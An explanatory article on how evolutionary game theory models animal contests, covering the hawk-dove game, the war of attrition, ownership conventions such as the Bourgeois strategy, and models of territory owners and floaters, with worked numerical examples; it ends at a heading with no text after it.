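# How ownership rules and the assessment of rivals keep contests from escalating

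## Why do rivals fight over things that are not worth the fight?

In the study of animal behaviour, a contest is an encounter that decides which of two individuals gets something they cannot both have, such as a territory or a mate. Biologists study contests with evolutionary game theory, which uses mathematics to work out which behaviours can last in a population when the success of each depends on what others do. Escalation is the move from display or retreat to a fight that can injure or exhaust the contestants.

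The field began when John Maynard Smith, a biologist at the University of Sussex, and George Price, of the Galton Laboratory in London, asked why animals of the same species rarely use their weapons on each other to full effect. Their examples in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973) included male snakes that wrestle without biting, mule deer bucks that stop attacking when an opponent turns and exposes its flank, and the Arabian oryx, whose horns point so far backwards that two males have to kneel to fight. The usual explanation at the time was that restraint is good for the species. But a male who did bite would win more mates and leave more offspring, and those offspring would bite too. Selection between groups could outweigh this only in rather special circumstances, so Maynard Smith and Price looked for a way that restraint might benefit the individual.

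A good theory has to explain why animals fight as well as why they hold back. Geoff Parker, whose work on dung flies made him another founder of the field, now thinks it overstated how peaceful animals are. Grodwohl and Parker (2023) write in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* that animals do fight, sometimes with serious harm to themselves.

### Strategies, payoffs and stability

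A strategy specifies what an individual will do in every situation it may face. It need not involve thought; a gene that makes a fish retreat from larger fish counts. A payoff is the change in an individual's expected number of offspring that results from the outcome. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, saw this as the main reason for using game theory on animals, because reproductive success puts food, wounds and lost time on one scale, while it is hard to do the same for money and death in people.

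An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that no rare alternative can beat once everyone uses it. Write E(J, I) for the payoff to an individual playing J against an opponent playing I. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of two things holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

When nearly everyone plays strategy I, a newcomer playing J almost always meets I. If J does worse against I than I does against itself, J dies out. If it does equally well, J players can increase by chance until they start to meet each other. Strategy I then resists J only if I does better against J than J does against itself.

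A strategy is stable only relative to the alternatives considered. A game can have more than one ESS, in which case the population's starting point determines where it ends up. A stable strategy need not be good for the population that plays it.

Maynard Smith and Price first applied the idea with a computer. They programmed five strategies, simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing, and scored 60 for a win, −100 for a serious injury and up to 20 for finishing quickly. Individuals that always fought dangerously averaged −19.5 against each other. In the same company an individual that fled at the first dangerous move averaged +19.5, so all-out fighting was not an ESS. The strategy they favoured was to fight conventionally and hit back if the opponent turned dangerous. (Two geneticists soon found a second stable outcome in the same game, a mixture of fighters and bullies, so the simulation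 did not single out retaliation as firmly as it had seemed to.)

### The hawk-dove game

The model that most people now associate with the 1973 paper is a later simplification, as Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, point out. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, reduced the choice to two actions. A Hawk escalates and continues until the opponent retreats or somebody suffers an injury. A Dove displays, and retreats if the opponent escalates. Winning is worth V, and the loser of a fight pays C (they wrote D for it). The rivals are equally matched, so each wins half of the fights, and two Doves have an equal chance of ending up with the resource. The payoffs to the individual on the left are:

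| | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Suppose first that V is less than C. A population of Doves is not stable, because a lone Hawk among them gets V every time while they average V/2. Nor is a population of Hawks, since (V − C)/2 is negative and a lone Dove, which gets 0, does better. What can be stable is a mixture in which Hawks and Doves do equally well. If the chance of meeting a Hawk is P, that requires

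P(V − C)/2 + (1 − P)V = (1 − P)V/2,

which gives P = V/C.

This is a mixed ESS. Each individual could escalate with probability P = V/C, or a fixed fraction V/C of the population could be lifelong Hawks. The equation shows only that nobody gains by switching. To be an ESS, the mixture must also do better against mutants than they do against each other. If the mutants escalate with a different probability Q, the difference is C(P − Q)²/2, which is always positive, so the mixture is stable.

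If the thing in dispute is worth V = 4 and the loser of a fight loses C = 10, rivals escalate 40% of the time, so both escalate in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of contests. The losses from these fights average 1.6 per contest, or 40% of the value of the thing in dispute. That leaves 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 for the two rivals, a mean payoff of 1.2 each. They would average 2 each if they settled every dispute peacefully.

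Each fighter in this example can expect −3 from a fight, but individuals choose whether to escalate before knowing what their rival will do. When 40% escalate, an individual that escalates wins the full 4 without a fight 60% of the time. These wins offset the losses from fights just enough that escalating and not escalating have the same average payoff. An individual that stopped escalating would therefore do no better, and if many stopped, the remaining Hawks would win more often without a fight. Fighting reduces the average payoff by 0.8 per individual per contest, and no individual can prevent this by changing its own behaviour.

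If V exceeds C, the mixture disappears and everyone escalates every time. Fighting is then worth it in the sense that a Hawk among Hawks does better than a Dove would, but it is still wasteful. With V = 12 and C = 10, each rival averages 1, compared with 6 if they settled peacefully. Leimar and McNamara connect this case with animals that have poor prospects if they lose. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, since at most one of them can inherit the colony, and male fig wasps injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge in a fig. V is therefore the difference between what the winner gets and what an uninjured loser can still expect elsewhere.

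At the mixed ESS the mean payoff is (1 − V/C)V/2, which rises with C, so a higher cost of losing leaves contestants better off on average. If the cost of losing in the example doubles from 10 to 20, only 20% escalate, fights make up 4% of contests, and the mean payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.6. A more valuable prize can also lower the mean payoff, and with C back at 10, raising V from 4 to 8 cuts it to 0.8. *Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) derives these effects and shows that they depend on behaviour adjusting to the new conditions. If 40% went on escalating after the cost had doubled, the mean payoff would drop to 0.4.

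### Waiting instead of fighting

In the hawk-dove game, two Doves settle their dispute without injury or lost time, but the game doesn't explain how. Maynard Smith raised the same doubt about his work with Price, where they had assumed that two restrained rivals could reach a result. If neither can hurt the other and neither has a reason to leave first, whoever persists longer wins. He called this a war of attrition.

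In the war of attrition, each rival chooses the most time and energy it will spend before leaving. The contest ends when the rival with the lower limit reaches it and leaves, and by then both have spent that amount. The winner gains the value of the resource, V, minus what it spent, while the loser spends the same amount and gains nothing.

No fixed limit can be an ESS. In a population where everyone gives up at the same limit m, a mutant that stays a moment longer wins every time. Limits also cannot keep rising forever, because two rivals with the same limit average V/2 − m, and once m passes V/2 it is better to leave at once and get nothing.

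The stable solution is to be unpredictable in a particular way. Imagine a contestant that has already waited a while and is considering whether to pay a small further amount d. Staying pays for itself if the chance that the rival leaves in that interval, multiplied by V, at least covers d. If the chance is exactly d/V at every moment, then leaving and staying are always equally good, however much the two have already spent. So a population whose members give up at this constant rate is in equilibrium. The limits they are willing to pay then follow an exponential distribution, with density

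p(x) = (1/V) e^(−x/V).

Maynard Smith also checked the second ESS condition. Against a rival with a fixed limit m, the exponential strategy's expected payoff exceeds that of m against itself by 2Ve^(−m/V) − 3V/2 + m, which is positive for every m.

Each rival gives up at rate 1/V, so the contest ends at rate 2/V and lasts, on average, until each has spent V/2. Together they spend V on average, the whole value of the prize. With V = 4, each rival wins 2 on average and spends 2. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, concluded that a contestant would do equally well never to enter, which they found rather unsatisfactory. This result depends on both rivals valuing the prize equally and knowing it. If valuations vary and each rival knows only its own, contestants gain something on average, but the waste is still large. With valuations spread evenly between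 0 and 1, the prize is worth 2/3 to the winner on average, and the two rivals together spend 1/3.

In a contest over food, Maynard Smith took V to be the energy the loser must spend to find another item like it, not the energy in the food itself. A payoff of zero therefore does not mean that the animals starve. When two birds dispute a territory, V is how much better it is to breed there than in the next-best place. He also noted that the population as a whole would do best with very short contests of random length, but individual selection does not produce them.

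Contests between Siamese fighting fish fit the war of attrition fairly well, since they vary greatly in length and the eventual winner and loser behave alike until near the end. The predicted shape of the distribution of contest lengths is less certain because it depends on Maynard Smith's assumption that cost rises in proportion to time. *Stable Equilibrium Strategies and Penalty Functions in a Game of Attrition* (Norman, Taylor and Robertson, 1977) examines that assumption. In Parker's dung flies, the times for which males wait at a cow pat for females follow the predicted curve, and males that leave early mate about as often as males that leave late. However, these males are competing as a crowd rather than in pairs. Struggles over a female also looked at first roughly like a symmetric war of attrition, but closer analysis showed that they were more likely to be unequal contests that favoured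 the male already holding her.

### How rivals differ

So far we have assumed that the rivals are identical, but real rivals rarely are. Maynard Smith and Parker sorted the differences between rivals into three kinds.

In a payoff asymmetry, one rival has more to gain from winning, or more to lose from giving way. A territory owner that has explored the ground and built a nest there would lose more by leaving than an intruder would. If winning is worth 12 to the owner and 4 to the intruder, and the loser of a fight ends up 10 worse off, then in a fight between equally strong rivals the owner gains 1 on average and the intruder loses 3.

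The rivals may also differ in resource-holding potential (RHP), which is a contestant's ability to win an escalated fight. Parker coined the term, originally as "resource-holding power", while thinking of male flies trying to keep hold of a female. Size and weapons contribute to RHP, and so does position, since the male on top of the female has a better grip than a male trying to dislodge him. When rivals differ in RHP, the chance of winning is no longer one half. With V = 4 and C = 10, a fight has a positive expected payoff only for a rival that wins more than 10/14 (about 71%) of the time. A contestant that wins 80% of its fights can expect +1.2 from one, while its opponent can expect −7.2.

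An uncorrelated asymmetry is a difference that both rivals can see and that affects neither the value of winning nor the chance of winning. The standard illustration is which rival arrived first, but Maynard Smith and Parker gave no true example because they doubted that any real difference leaves both completely unaffected. They used the pure case for the sake of argument. If such a difference could settle a contest, then the advantages owners have in nature would not be too small to explain why intruders leave.

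They concluded that contests are likely to cause injuries or waste a lot of time when rivals have no difference to settle them by. Maynard Smith observed that rational beings stuck in a war of attrition would agree to toss a coin and have the loser leave immediately. In the running example, each would then average 2 and neither would get hurt. Animals can't toss a coin, and even if they could, nobody would enforce the result. The loser could still escalate, and would benefit if the winner backed down. Ownership might settle contests instead, if owners escalate and intruders retreat (the Bourgeois strategy). So might some way for the weaker rival to find out that it is weaker before the losses mount up. But either would have to last among individuals that don't care about each other's losses and will break the rule as soon as they benefit from breaking it.

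## How can a difference that changes nothing settle a dispute?

Ownership can settle a dispute even if it gives the owner no advantage in a fight. In one version of the hawk-dove game, one rival is the owner, who already holds the thing in dispute, and the other is an intruder who wants it. Both know their roles for certain, and nothing else about the game changes. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, a chapter of his book on evolutionary game theory, added a third strategy called Bourgeois, which plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder.

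### Why nobody gains by breaking the rule

Suppose that V = 4 and C = 10, that everyone plays Bourgeois, and that each individual is the owner in half of its contests. A newcomer with a different strategy meets a retreating intruder whenever it is the owner, and a fighting owner whenever it is the intruder. As owner it gets 4 if it escalates and 2 on average if it only displays. As intruder it gets 0 if it retreats and can expect −3 if it fights. The average payoffs against a Bourgeois population are therefore:

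| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bourgeois** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Hawk** | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| **Anti-Bourgeois** (Dove as owner, Hawk as intruder) | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |

The general proof covers every possible mutant at once. Let a mutant escalate with probability a when it is the owner and with probability b when it is the intruder. Against Bourgeois it earns

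V(1 + a)/4 − b(C − V)/4.

A strategy's payoff against Bourgeois rises with a and, if V is less than C, falls with b. It is therefore highest when a = 1 and b = 0, which is Bourgeois itself. Every other strategy does worse against Bourgeois, so Bourgeois is an ESS.

Members of a Bourgeois population never fight each other and average 2 per contest, as they would if they tossed a coin. A population that escalates 40% of the time averages 1.2, and it is no longer stable once its members can tell owners from intruders. Hawk and Dove do equally well in it, so a rare Bourgeois mutant also averages 1.2. But two Bourgeois individuals average 2 when they meet, while an individual that escalates 40% of the time averages only 0.8 against a Bourgeois opponent. Bourgeois mutants therefore spread as soon as there are enough of them to meet each other.

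The proof doesn't depend on what "owner" means. Every step still works if the two roles are swapped, so anti-Bourgeois is an ESS under the same condition. In an anti-Bourgeois population, the intruder takes the resource and the owner leaves without a fight. Anti-Bourgeois earns 2 there, Dove 1, Hawk 0.5, and Bourgeois −0.5. In a mix of Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois, the more common one does better. With 60% Bourgeois, for example, Bourgeois averages 1 and anti-Bourgeois 0.5. Neither rule has a payoff advantage over the other, so the starting point decides which one a population ends up with. Yet Bourgeois is far more common in nature, and something this model leaves out must explain why.

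### Owners who wait and intruders who leave

Maynard Smith had already found the same pair of rules in the war of attrition, where rivals wait instead of fighting. He labelled one contestant in each dispute A and the other B, and the labels had no effect on how long either could last. His strategy was to persist as A up to a cost M greater than V, the value of the resource, and to leave at once as B. Two individuals that follow it never wait, so each averages V/2.

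Suppose the prize is worth V = 4 and the rule is that A persists up to a cost of M = 5 while B leaves at once. A mutant that ignores the labels and always waits up to a cost of 3 gains 4 as A but loses 3 as B, for an average of 0.5. A mutant with a limit of 6 wins in both roles, but as B it bears a cost of 5 for a prize worth 4, so it averages 1.5. Individuals that give up at random, as in the war of attrition without labels, average about 1.15. All of these fall short of the average of 2 that followers of the rule get against each other. The opposite rule, in which A leaves and B persists, works equally well. When each rival knows only its own valuation of the prize, Nalebuff and Riley found a continuum of equilibria in which rivals in the two roles behave differently.

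Maynard Smith tested his rule only against strategies that ignore the label. An owner could also follow the rule but be ready to give up after a loss of 1 instead of 5. As long as every intruder leaves at once, this owner does as well as any other, so selection does not remove it. If such owners became common by chance, intruders that stayed a little longer would start to win. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein call the way an animal behaves when it does fight its "reserve strategy". They found that either rule can be an ESS only if the reserve strategy is damaging enough, even though animals that follow the rule normally never show it. Occasional intruders that fail to leave, perhaps because they have mistaken their role, would put owners that give up early at a disadvantage.

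The hawk-dove version is safer in this respect. When the intruder only displays, an owner that also displays gets half of V on average, while one that escalates gets all of it, so selection favours owners that escalate even if no intruder ever does. In both games, though, the rule holds only if an intruder that breaks it loses more than it gains. That requires M to exceed V when the rivals wait, and C to exceed V when they fight. An owner can always raise M by waiting longer, but C depends on how badly the animals can hurt each other.

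### Why mixing disappears

The economist Reinhard Selten proved in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1988, first published in 1980) that if opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) must be pure. A pure strategy prescribes one definite action in each role, with no randomness.

The reason is the second ESS condition. In the hawk-dove game without roles, Hawk and Dove earn the same against the 40% mixture, so a mutant that escalates more often does no worse at first. It fails only because mutants also meet each other and then fight too much.

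Now take a mutant that always escalates as owner and escalates 40% of the time as intruder. Against the ordinary population it averages 1.2, like everyone else. When two of these mutants meet, only one is the owner, so only one behaves unusually. The mutant intruder suffers from facing an owner that always fights, but an ordinary intruder would suffer just as much. Mutants and ordinary individuals both average 0 against mutants, so mutants are no longer at a disadvantage when they meet each other.

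Nothing therefore returns the population to the mixture once it drifts away. When owners escalate more than 40% of the time, intruders do better by not escalating. If owners escalate half of the time, for example, an intruder that escalates gets 0.5 on average and one that doesn't gets 1. As intruders escalate less, owners gain more by escalating, and the population moves all the way to Bourgeois. If owners drift below 40%, the same process leads to anti-Bourgeois.

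Geritz's Helsinki lecture notes, *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011), give a short proof of a slightly stronger result. With distinct roles, a strategy is an ESS exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that an individual that changes its behaviour in either role does worse. A mixed strategy can't meet this condition, because mixing is a best response only when the mixed actions are equally good, and switching to just one of them then does no worse.

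Selten's theorem holds even when contestants have incomplete information about each other's roles, but it requires opponents to be in different roles. An owner doesn't normally meet another owner of the same thing, but large animals meet other large animals and old ones meet other old ones. Kôno (2010), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Based on Bayesian Games*, found that mixed strategies can be stable in the hawk-dove game when such meetings are possible. He also showed that the theorem applies to each role separately, so behaviour in a role has to be pure if individuals in that role never meet each other, whatever happens in the other role.

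### What holds the rule in place

An intruder retreats because it expects −3 from fighting a committed owner and 0 from leaving. The owner escalates because it gets 4 from an intruder that leaves and would average only 2 by displaying.

In this example, if an intruder does fight, the owner can also expect −3, so it would have done better to give up the resource. Owners escalate because they have to choose before they know what the intruder will do, and nearly all intruders leave. The model would need changing for animals that can see an opponent commit itself before they decide.

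Respect for possession can last without a third party to punish violators. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had argued that a social norm can survive only if a second norm enforces it, a third enforces the second, and so on. Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, replies that respect for possession needs no such hierarchy, and treats it as a possible origin of human property rules such as "finders keepers."

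Yee also drops the assumption that everybody owns something half of the time. In a large population with one plot of land for every ten individuals, where all have the same chance of holding a plot, an individual is the owner in only about 9% of its encounters. With V = 4 and C = 10, following the rule then earns about 0.36 per encounter, compared with 0.18 for a Dove and −2.36 for a Hawk. So the rule survives scarcity in his model, as long as everyone has some chance of owning. It is less clear that individuals with no prospect of ever owning anything would go along with it. (Yee calls this strategy the only ESS when fighting costs more than it can gain, but he did not include the opposite rule among the alternatives.)

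The owner does not have to be stronger for the rule to work. The primatologist Hans Kummer showed this with hamadryas baboons, a species in which males keep long-term possession of particular females. As Maynard Smith and Parker describe the experiment, he put a male and an unfamiliar female together for 15 minutes while a second male could watch. When Kummer let the second male in, that male avoided conflict and left the female with the first. Kummer later reversed the two males' roles with another female, and again the male that arrived first kept her. If strength had decided the matter, the same male should have won both times. Maynard Smith and Parker describe the asymmetry only as "almost" uncorrelated, because the first male had already spent some effort on winning the female over and might have slightly more to lose.

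Maynard Smith and Parker studied the case in which ownership gives no advantage to show that the size of an owner's advantage need not matter. They found something similar for differences that do affect who would win a fight. Horn size, for example, can settle a contest even if it is a poor guide to who would win, provided that both rivals can see accurately whose horns are larger. If they can't, both may conclude that their own are larger, and they fight. How accurately rivals can judge the difference therefore matters more than how well it predicts the winner.

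The difference also has to be easy to detect. Geritz considers an individual that loses some payoff by finding out its role before it acts. In the running example, the rule remains stable only if this loss is below 1, because a Dove that never checks its role averages 1 less than a follower of the rule. If V rises to 8, the limit falls to 0.5, and the Hawk sets it instead of the Dove. Geritz criticises his own model for assuming that each role is equally likely, which is wrong for strength, since a strong individual usually meets weaker ones. He regards ownership as usually clear to both sides, while strength may take a demanding display to establish.

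### Ownership as a signal

Ownership here produces what economists call a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. An outside device chooses a combination of actions at random, and each player learns only its own part. The device's probabilities form an equilibrium if each player does best by following its part, given that the others follow theirs.

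The Bourgeois rule fits this definition, with ownership as the signal "Hawk" and intrusion as the signal "Dove". In every contest the device gives "Hawk" to one individual and "Dove" to the other, and each is equally likely to get either signal. An individual that receives "Hawk" knows that its rival has received "Dove", so it gets 4 by complying and 2 by displaying instead. An individual that receives "Dove" knows that its rival has received "Hawk", so it gets 0 by complying and −3 by fighting, and neither individual gains by disobeying.

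A traffic light works in the same way. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* describes drivers who meet at a junction without lights. Acting alone, each can do no better than toss a biased coin to decide whether to cross, and because they toss separately, sometimes both go. A light makes their choices depend on each other by showing green to one driver and red to the other. The driver at the red light has a good reason to stop even if no police officer is watching, because the cross traffic is moving.

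A coin toss that both rivals can see would settle a dispute as well as a traffic light does, and ownership makes the coin unnecessary because one rival was there first. But a coin gives both sides an even chance in every dispute, and a traffic light changes every minute or so, whereas possession can stay with the same individual for years. An individual that is always the intruder gets a payoff of 0 every time.

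*Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* considers animal conflicts in which roles do not affect payoffs, as in Selten's model. It proves that the patterns of behaviour an ESS can produce in these conflicts are exactly the symmetric correlated equilibria in which disobeying a signal is always strictly worse, with the signals coming from nature.

An arbitrary difference could therefore support other patterns besides the two ownership rules. For example, a cue might sometimes lead both rivals to display and otherwise make one a Hawk and the other a Dove. In the running example, an individual with the "Dove" signal should obey it as long as the chance that its rival is also displaying is below 60%, which is the case if the cue makes both display in fewer than three contests out of seven. If the cue makes both display more often than that, the individual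 would do better to ignore the signal and escalate.

Guala and Hindriks (2014), in *A Unified Social Ontology*, use correlated equilibrium to explain human institutions. They argue that institutions are both rules and equilibria of games, whereas philosophers have tended to treat them as one or the other. In a correlated equilibrium, each player follows a rule of the form "if X then do Y" and has a reason to follow it as long as others do. Respect for possession is a simple case, with the rule "if you hold it, defend it, and if someone else holds it, leave it".

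Ownership also has an advantage over labels that individuals choose for themselves, because two rivals could both claim the winning label but can't both have arrived first. Herold and Kuzmics study the harder problem of chosen labels in *The evolution of taking roles*. In their model, individuals adopt visible labels that have no direct effect on payoffs, then act on their own label and their opponent's.

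### When the prize is worth the fight

All of this depends on V being less than C. Suppose that V = 12 and C = 10, so that a fight between equals is worth +1 to each side on average. In a Bourgeois population, everybody averages 6. A Hawk gets 12 as owner and 1 as intruder, which averages 6.5, so Hawks spread. Once Hawks are common, Bourgeois still does worse, earning 0.5 against Hawks while Hawks earn 1 against each other. The average payoff falls from 6 to 1, even though each individual does better at every step by fighting than by respecting the rule. The opposite rule collapses in the same way. If V and C are equal, an intruder does equally well by fighting or leaving, and Geritz notes that the game then has no ESS.

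The rule weakens well before that point. In a Bourgeois population, an individual that respects ownership outperforms a Hawk by (C − V)/4. With C = 10, the advantage is 1.5 when V = 4 but only 0.25 when V = 9.

V depends on what the loser can find elsewhere. A male great tit that fails to get a territory in a wood can still breed in a hedgerow, though with less success. Male red grouse set up territories in autumn, and those that fail usually die during the winter. On this reasoning, grouse should be much more willing to fight than tits. Maynard Smith and Parker were not sure that animals follow this pattern. More aggressive grouse do get larger territories, but there was no obvious sign that they suffered more injuries, and Maynard Smith and Parker could not explain what stops grouse from becoming even more aggressive.

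## Will those who own nothing respect those who do?

Red grouse that are unlikely to survive the winter without a territory have little reason to respect the claims of those that hold one. In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Alan Grafen (1987) used this kind of reasoning to make a general objection to the Bourgeois strategy. He accepted Maynard Smith and Parker's proof that the strategy is stable when V is less than C. But V and C depend on how the rest of the population behaves, and when everyone respects ownership, V goes up and C goes down.

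### What a floater has to lose

A floater is an animal that has no territory and looks for a vacant or weakly held one. Suppose a floater that always retreats can expect F offspring over the rest of its life, while an owner can expect W. The value of winning a territory is then V = W − F. A floater that loses a fight can expect C fewer offspring than one that retreats. Since a floater that retreats can expect only F offspring, C is at most F, even if every loser dies.

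V can therefore be less than C only if W is less than 2F, that is, if an owner expects fewer than twice as many offspring as a floater. The earlier example, with V = 4 and C = 10, meets this condition because its animals do well without the territory. If every loser dies, a floater that retreats can still expect 10 offspring, compared with 14 for an owner. If instead the floater could expect 0.1 offspring and the owner 10, V would be 9.9 and C at most 0.1. That floater should fight, and Grafen calls animals in its position desperados.

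Floaters become desperate when territories last for some time, breeding requires a territory, and vacant territories are rare. Small departures from these conditions change little. If there are no vacancies at all, a floater that retreats will never breed, so C is zero and V cannot be less than C.

Respect for ownership gives floaters, the animals without territories, more reason to fight. If floaters never challenge owners, a territory stays with whoever holds it, so winning one is worth a lot and a floater that retreats has poor prospects. In a population that fights all the time, the winner of a territory soon loses it again, and a loser that survives may soon win one. Winning is then worth less, and a loser that dies misses more chances to own a territory.

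Maynard Smith and Parker had reasoned that if ownership can settle disputes when it makes no difference to who would win, it should do so even more easily when owners are stronger. Grafen's argument also applies to stronger owners. A floater that wins with probability p should fight if

p(W − F) > (1 − p)C.

With W = 10, F = 0.1 and death for every loser, a floater should attack if it has more than a 1% chance of winning. Even an owner that showed it was much stronger could not persuade such a floater to leave, and would have to fight.

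Grafen's explanation for why owners nevertheless appear to win nearly all the time begins with how floaters search. A floater looking for a vacancy has to provoke the owner, if there is one, into showing itself, and then leave. A floater that has decided to fight may first test several owners to find the weakest. An observer would record each of these visits as a win for the owner, and these visits would far outnumber the one serious fight at the end.

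### Which differences create permanent losers

Differences other than ownership can raise the same problem. Grafen calls a difference between rivals a divisive asymmetry if respecting it means that some individuals will always be on the losing side from some point in their lives onward. Ownership of long-lasting territories is divisive if vacancies rarely arise.

Adult size is divisive if only the winners of contests breed. If larger animals always won without a fight, the smallest adult would never win a contest and so would never breed. It would have nothing to lose by fighting, even against a rival that would probably beat it.

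A rule that makes some individuals lose today can last if they can expect to win later. If younger animals give way to older ones, the young can expect to win once they are old, and a young animal that dies in a fight loses the offspring it would have had later. The opposite rule, in which the old give way to the young, is divisive because an old animal never becomes young again.

### Why floaters might wait

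Grafen's argument explains why floaters fight, but not why they would fight less than owners. An owner that loses its territory becomes a floater, so it has as much to lose as a floater has to gain. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, made this point and added that the supply of vacancies isn't fixed. If many floaters die in fights, the survivors have fewer competitors for each vacancy.

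The population in their model consists of owners and floaters. Each owner produces one offspring per unit of time, and newborns start life as floaters. Owners die from causes other than fighting at rate μT and floaters at rate μF. When an owner dies, the nearest floater takes over the territory. Each floater also visits ν occupied territories per unit of time and meets the owner every time.

Owners escalate with probability x and floaters with probability y. If only one escalates, it gets the territory. If neither does, each has an equal chance of getting it. If both do, they fight, each is equally likely to win, and the loser dies with probability δ. The value of a territory, V, and the cost of losing, C, follow from these rates and from what everyone else does, rather than being fixed in advance.

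The number of floaters per territory settles at

n = (1 − μT)/(μF + νδxy).

More fighting makes the denominator larger, so there are fewer floaters. Each floater then finds vacancies at rate μT/n, which rises as the others die. An owner killed in a fight leaves no vacancy, because its killer takes over. When owners always defend, a floater does better to wait than to fight if it finds vacancies at a rate above μF/δ.

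Kokko and colleagues plot a case in which owners and floaters both die at rate 0.5, a floater visits 10 territories per unit of time, and half of all losers die. Waiting is better than challenging if a floater finds more than one vacancy per unit of time. If no floater ever challenged an owner, there would be one floater per territory, each finding vacancies at rate 0.5, so challenging would be better. If every floater always challenged, there would be one floater for every 11 territories, each finding vacancies at rate 5.5, so waiting would be much better. The two options are equally good when floaters challenge on 10% of their visits.

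This is a mixed strategy in a game with distinct roles, which Selten's theorem seems to rule out. His proof assumes that an individual's payoff depends only on its own behaviour and its opponent's, but here it also depends on how many other floaters are alive. If floaters start to challenge more often, more of them die and waiting becomes better, which brings the population back to the mixture.

Owners' behavior has no such balancing effect. When more owners defend, more floaters die in fights, so the remaining owners get fewer visits from floaters and their territories become more valuable. This makes defending even more worthwhile, so owners either always defend or never do.

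### Four possible outcomes

Four combinations of behaviour can be stable:

| Outcome | Owners | Floaters | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No respect** | Always defend | Always challenge | Floaters die young, owners live long, floaters visit few territories, fights rarely kill |
| **Partial respect** | Always defend | Sometimes challenge | Owners live too long for full respect, but fights kill enough floaters to make waiting worthwhile for the rest |
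| **Full respect** | Always defend | Never challenge | Owners often die of other causes, and fights are dangerous |
| **Paradoxical** | Never defend | Always take over | Owners die young, floaters live long and visit many territories, fights often kill |

A population in which nobody escalates is never stable, because a floater that does escalate gets a territory for free.

Full respect requires μT to be greater than 1/(1 + δ), a condition closely related to Grafen's argument. In a population of constant size, a newborn floater leaves one offspring on average, and an owner that nobody challenges leaves 1/μT. Winning a fight therefore gains a floater 1/μT − 1 offspring on average. Losing reduces its expected offspring by δ, because it dies with probability δ and would otherwise expect one. Floaters respect owners if the gain is smaller than this reduction. Full respect is therefore stable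 only when owners do little better than floaters. An owner must expect fewer than two offspring even if every loser dies, and fewer than 1.1 if one loser in ten dies.

If owners live longer than this, floaters challenge them with probability

y = μF[1 − (1 + δ)μT]/(δ²νμT),

or always, if the formula gives more than 1. In the plotted case, raising the owners' death rate from 0.5 to 0.7 would lead to full respect, since the threshold is 2/3. Reducing the chance that a loser dies from 50% to 10% has the opposite effect, and every floater challenges every owner it meets. Floaters still die in fights, but the survivors find only 1.5 vacancies per unit of time and would need to find 5 for waiting to be better.

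The paradoxical outcome, in which owners always give way, can be stable in both versions of the plotted case (δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1). An owner would then receive 10 visits per unit of time and would usually lose its territory long before producing any offspring. Being an owner would be worth only about 5% more than being a floater, which is too little to justify risking death. The paradoxical outcome is stable whenever full or partial respect is stable, so the stability conditions alone cannot explain why owners usually keep what they have.

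### Where evolution goes from constant fighting

Kokko and colleagues therefore asked which outcome a population would reach. They started from a population in which everyone always fights, reasoning that respect for ownership must have evolved from a state without it. They drew 1,000 random sets of values, with the death rates and δ between 0 and 1 and the number of visits between 0 and 10. Respect for ownership did not evolve in 398 cases. Full or partial respect evolved in 592 cases, and the paradoxical outcome in only 10. In those 10 cases, the owners' background death rate was on average 44 times that of floaters, which seems very unlikely in nature.

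These numbers depend on the ranges that Kokko and colleagues chose. They drew δ evenly between 0 and 1, so a lost fight is fatal half of the time on average, and few animals fight so dangerously. The condition for full respect holds in about 31% of these draws, but it would hold in fewer than 5% if no more than one loser in ten died. The 592 cases also include populations in which floaters challenge owners most of the time. The simulations are good evidence that the paradoxical outcome is rare, but weaker evidence that respect for ownership is common.

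Partial respect for ownership can also be violent. In the case where floaters challenge on only 10% of their visits, fights cause a quarter of all deaths. If every floater always challenged, fights would cause 45%. Fights cause so many deaths partly because floaters make so many visits and partly because so many losers die.

### Strong owners and weak floaters

So far in the model, both contestants have been equally likely to win a fight. Parker suggested in 1974 that strong individuals accumulate as owners because they win their fights, which would give floaters a reason to be careful. Kokko and colleagues tested this by making some newborns strong and others weak. Individuals know whether they are owners or floaters but not how strong they or their rivals are.

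In one example, half of all newborns are strong and a strong individual always beats a weak one. At the stable outcome, 94% of owners are strong, compared with 48% of floaters, so a floater that fights wins only about 27% of the time. Floaters become only a little more careful, challenging owners in about 23% of encounters, compared with about 40% when everyone is equally strong.

Differences in strength can produce a little respect where there was none. In another example, where 35% of losers die, floaters always challenge owners of equal strength, but they challenge 78% of the time if strength varies and the stronger rival always wins. Kokko and colleagues concluded that differences in strength slightly reinforce a tendency to respect ownership that their model already produces without them.

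These differences affect who wins more than they affect who challenges. In a population with no respect for ownership, owners can win most fights because they are stronger. Grafen distinguished respect for ownership from respect for owners, who in his view hold their territories because they are bigger and better fighters.

### Relaxing the other assumptions

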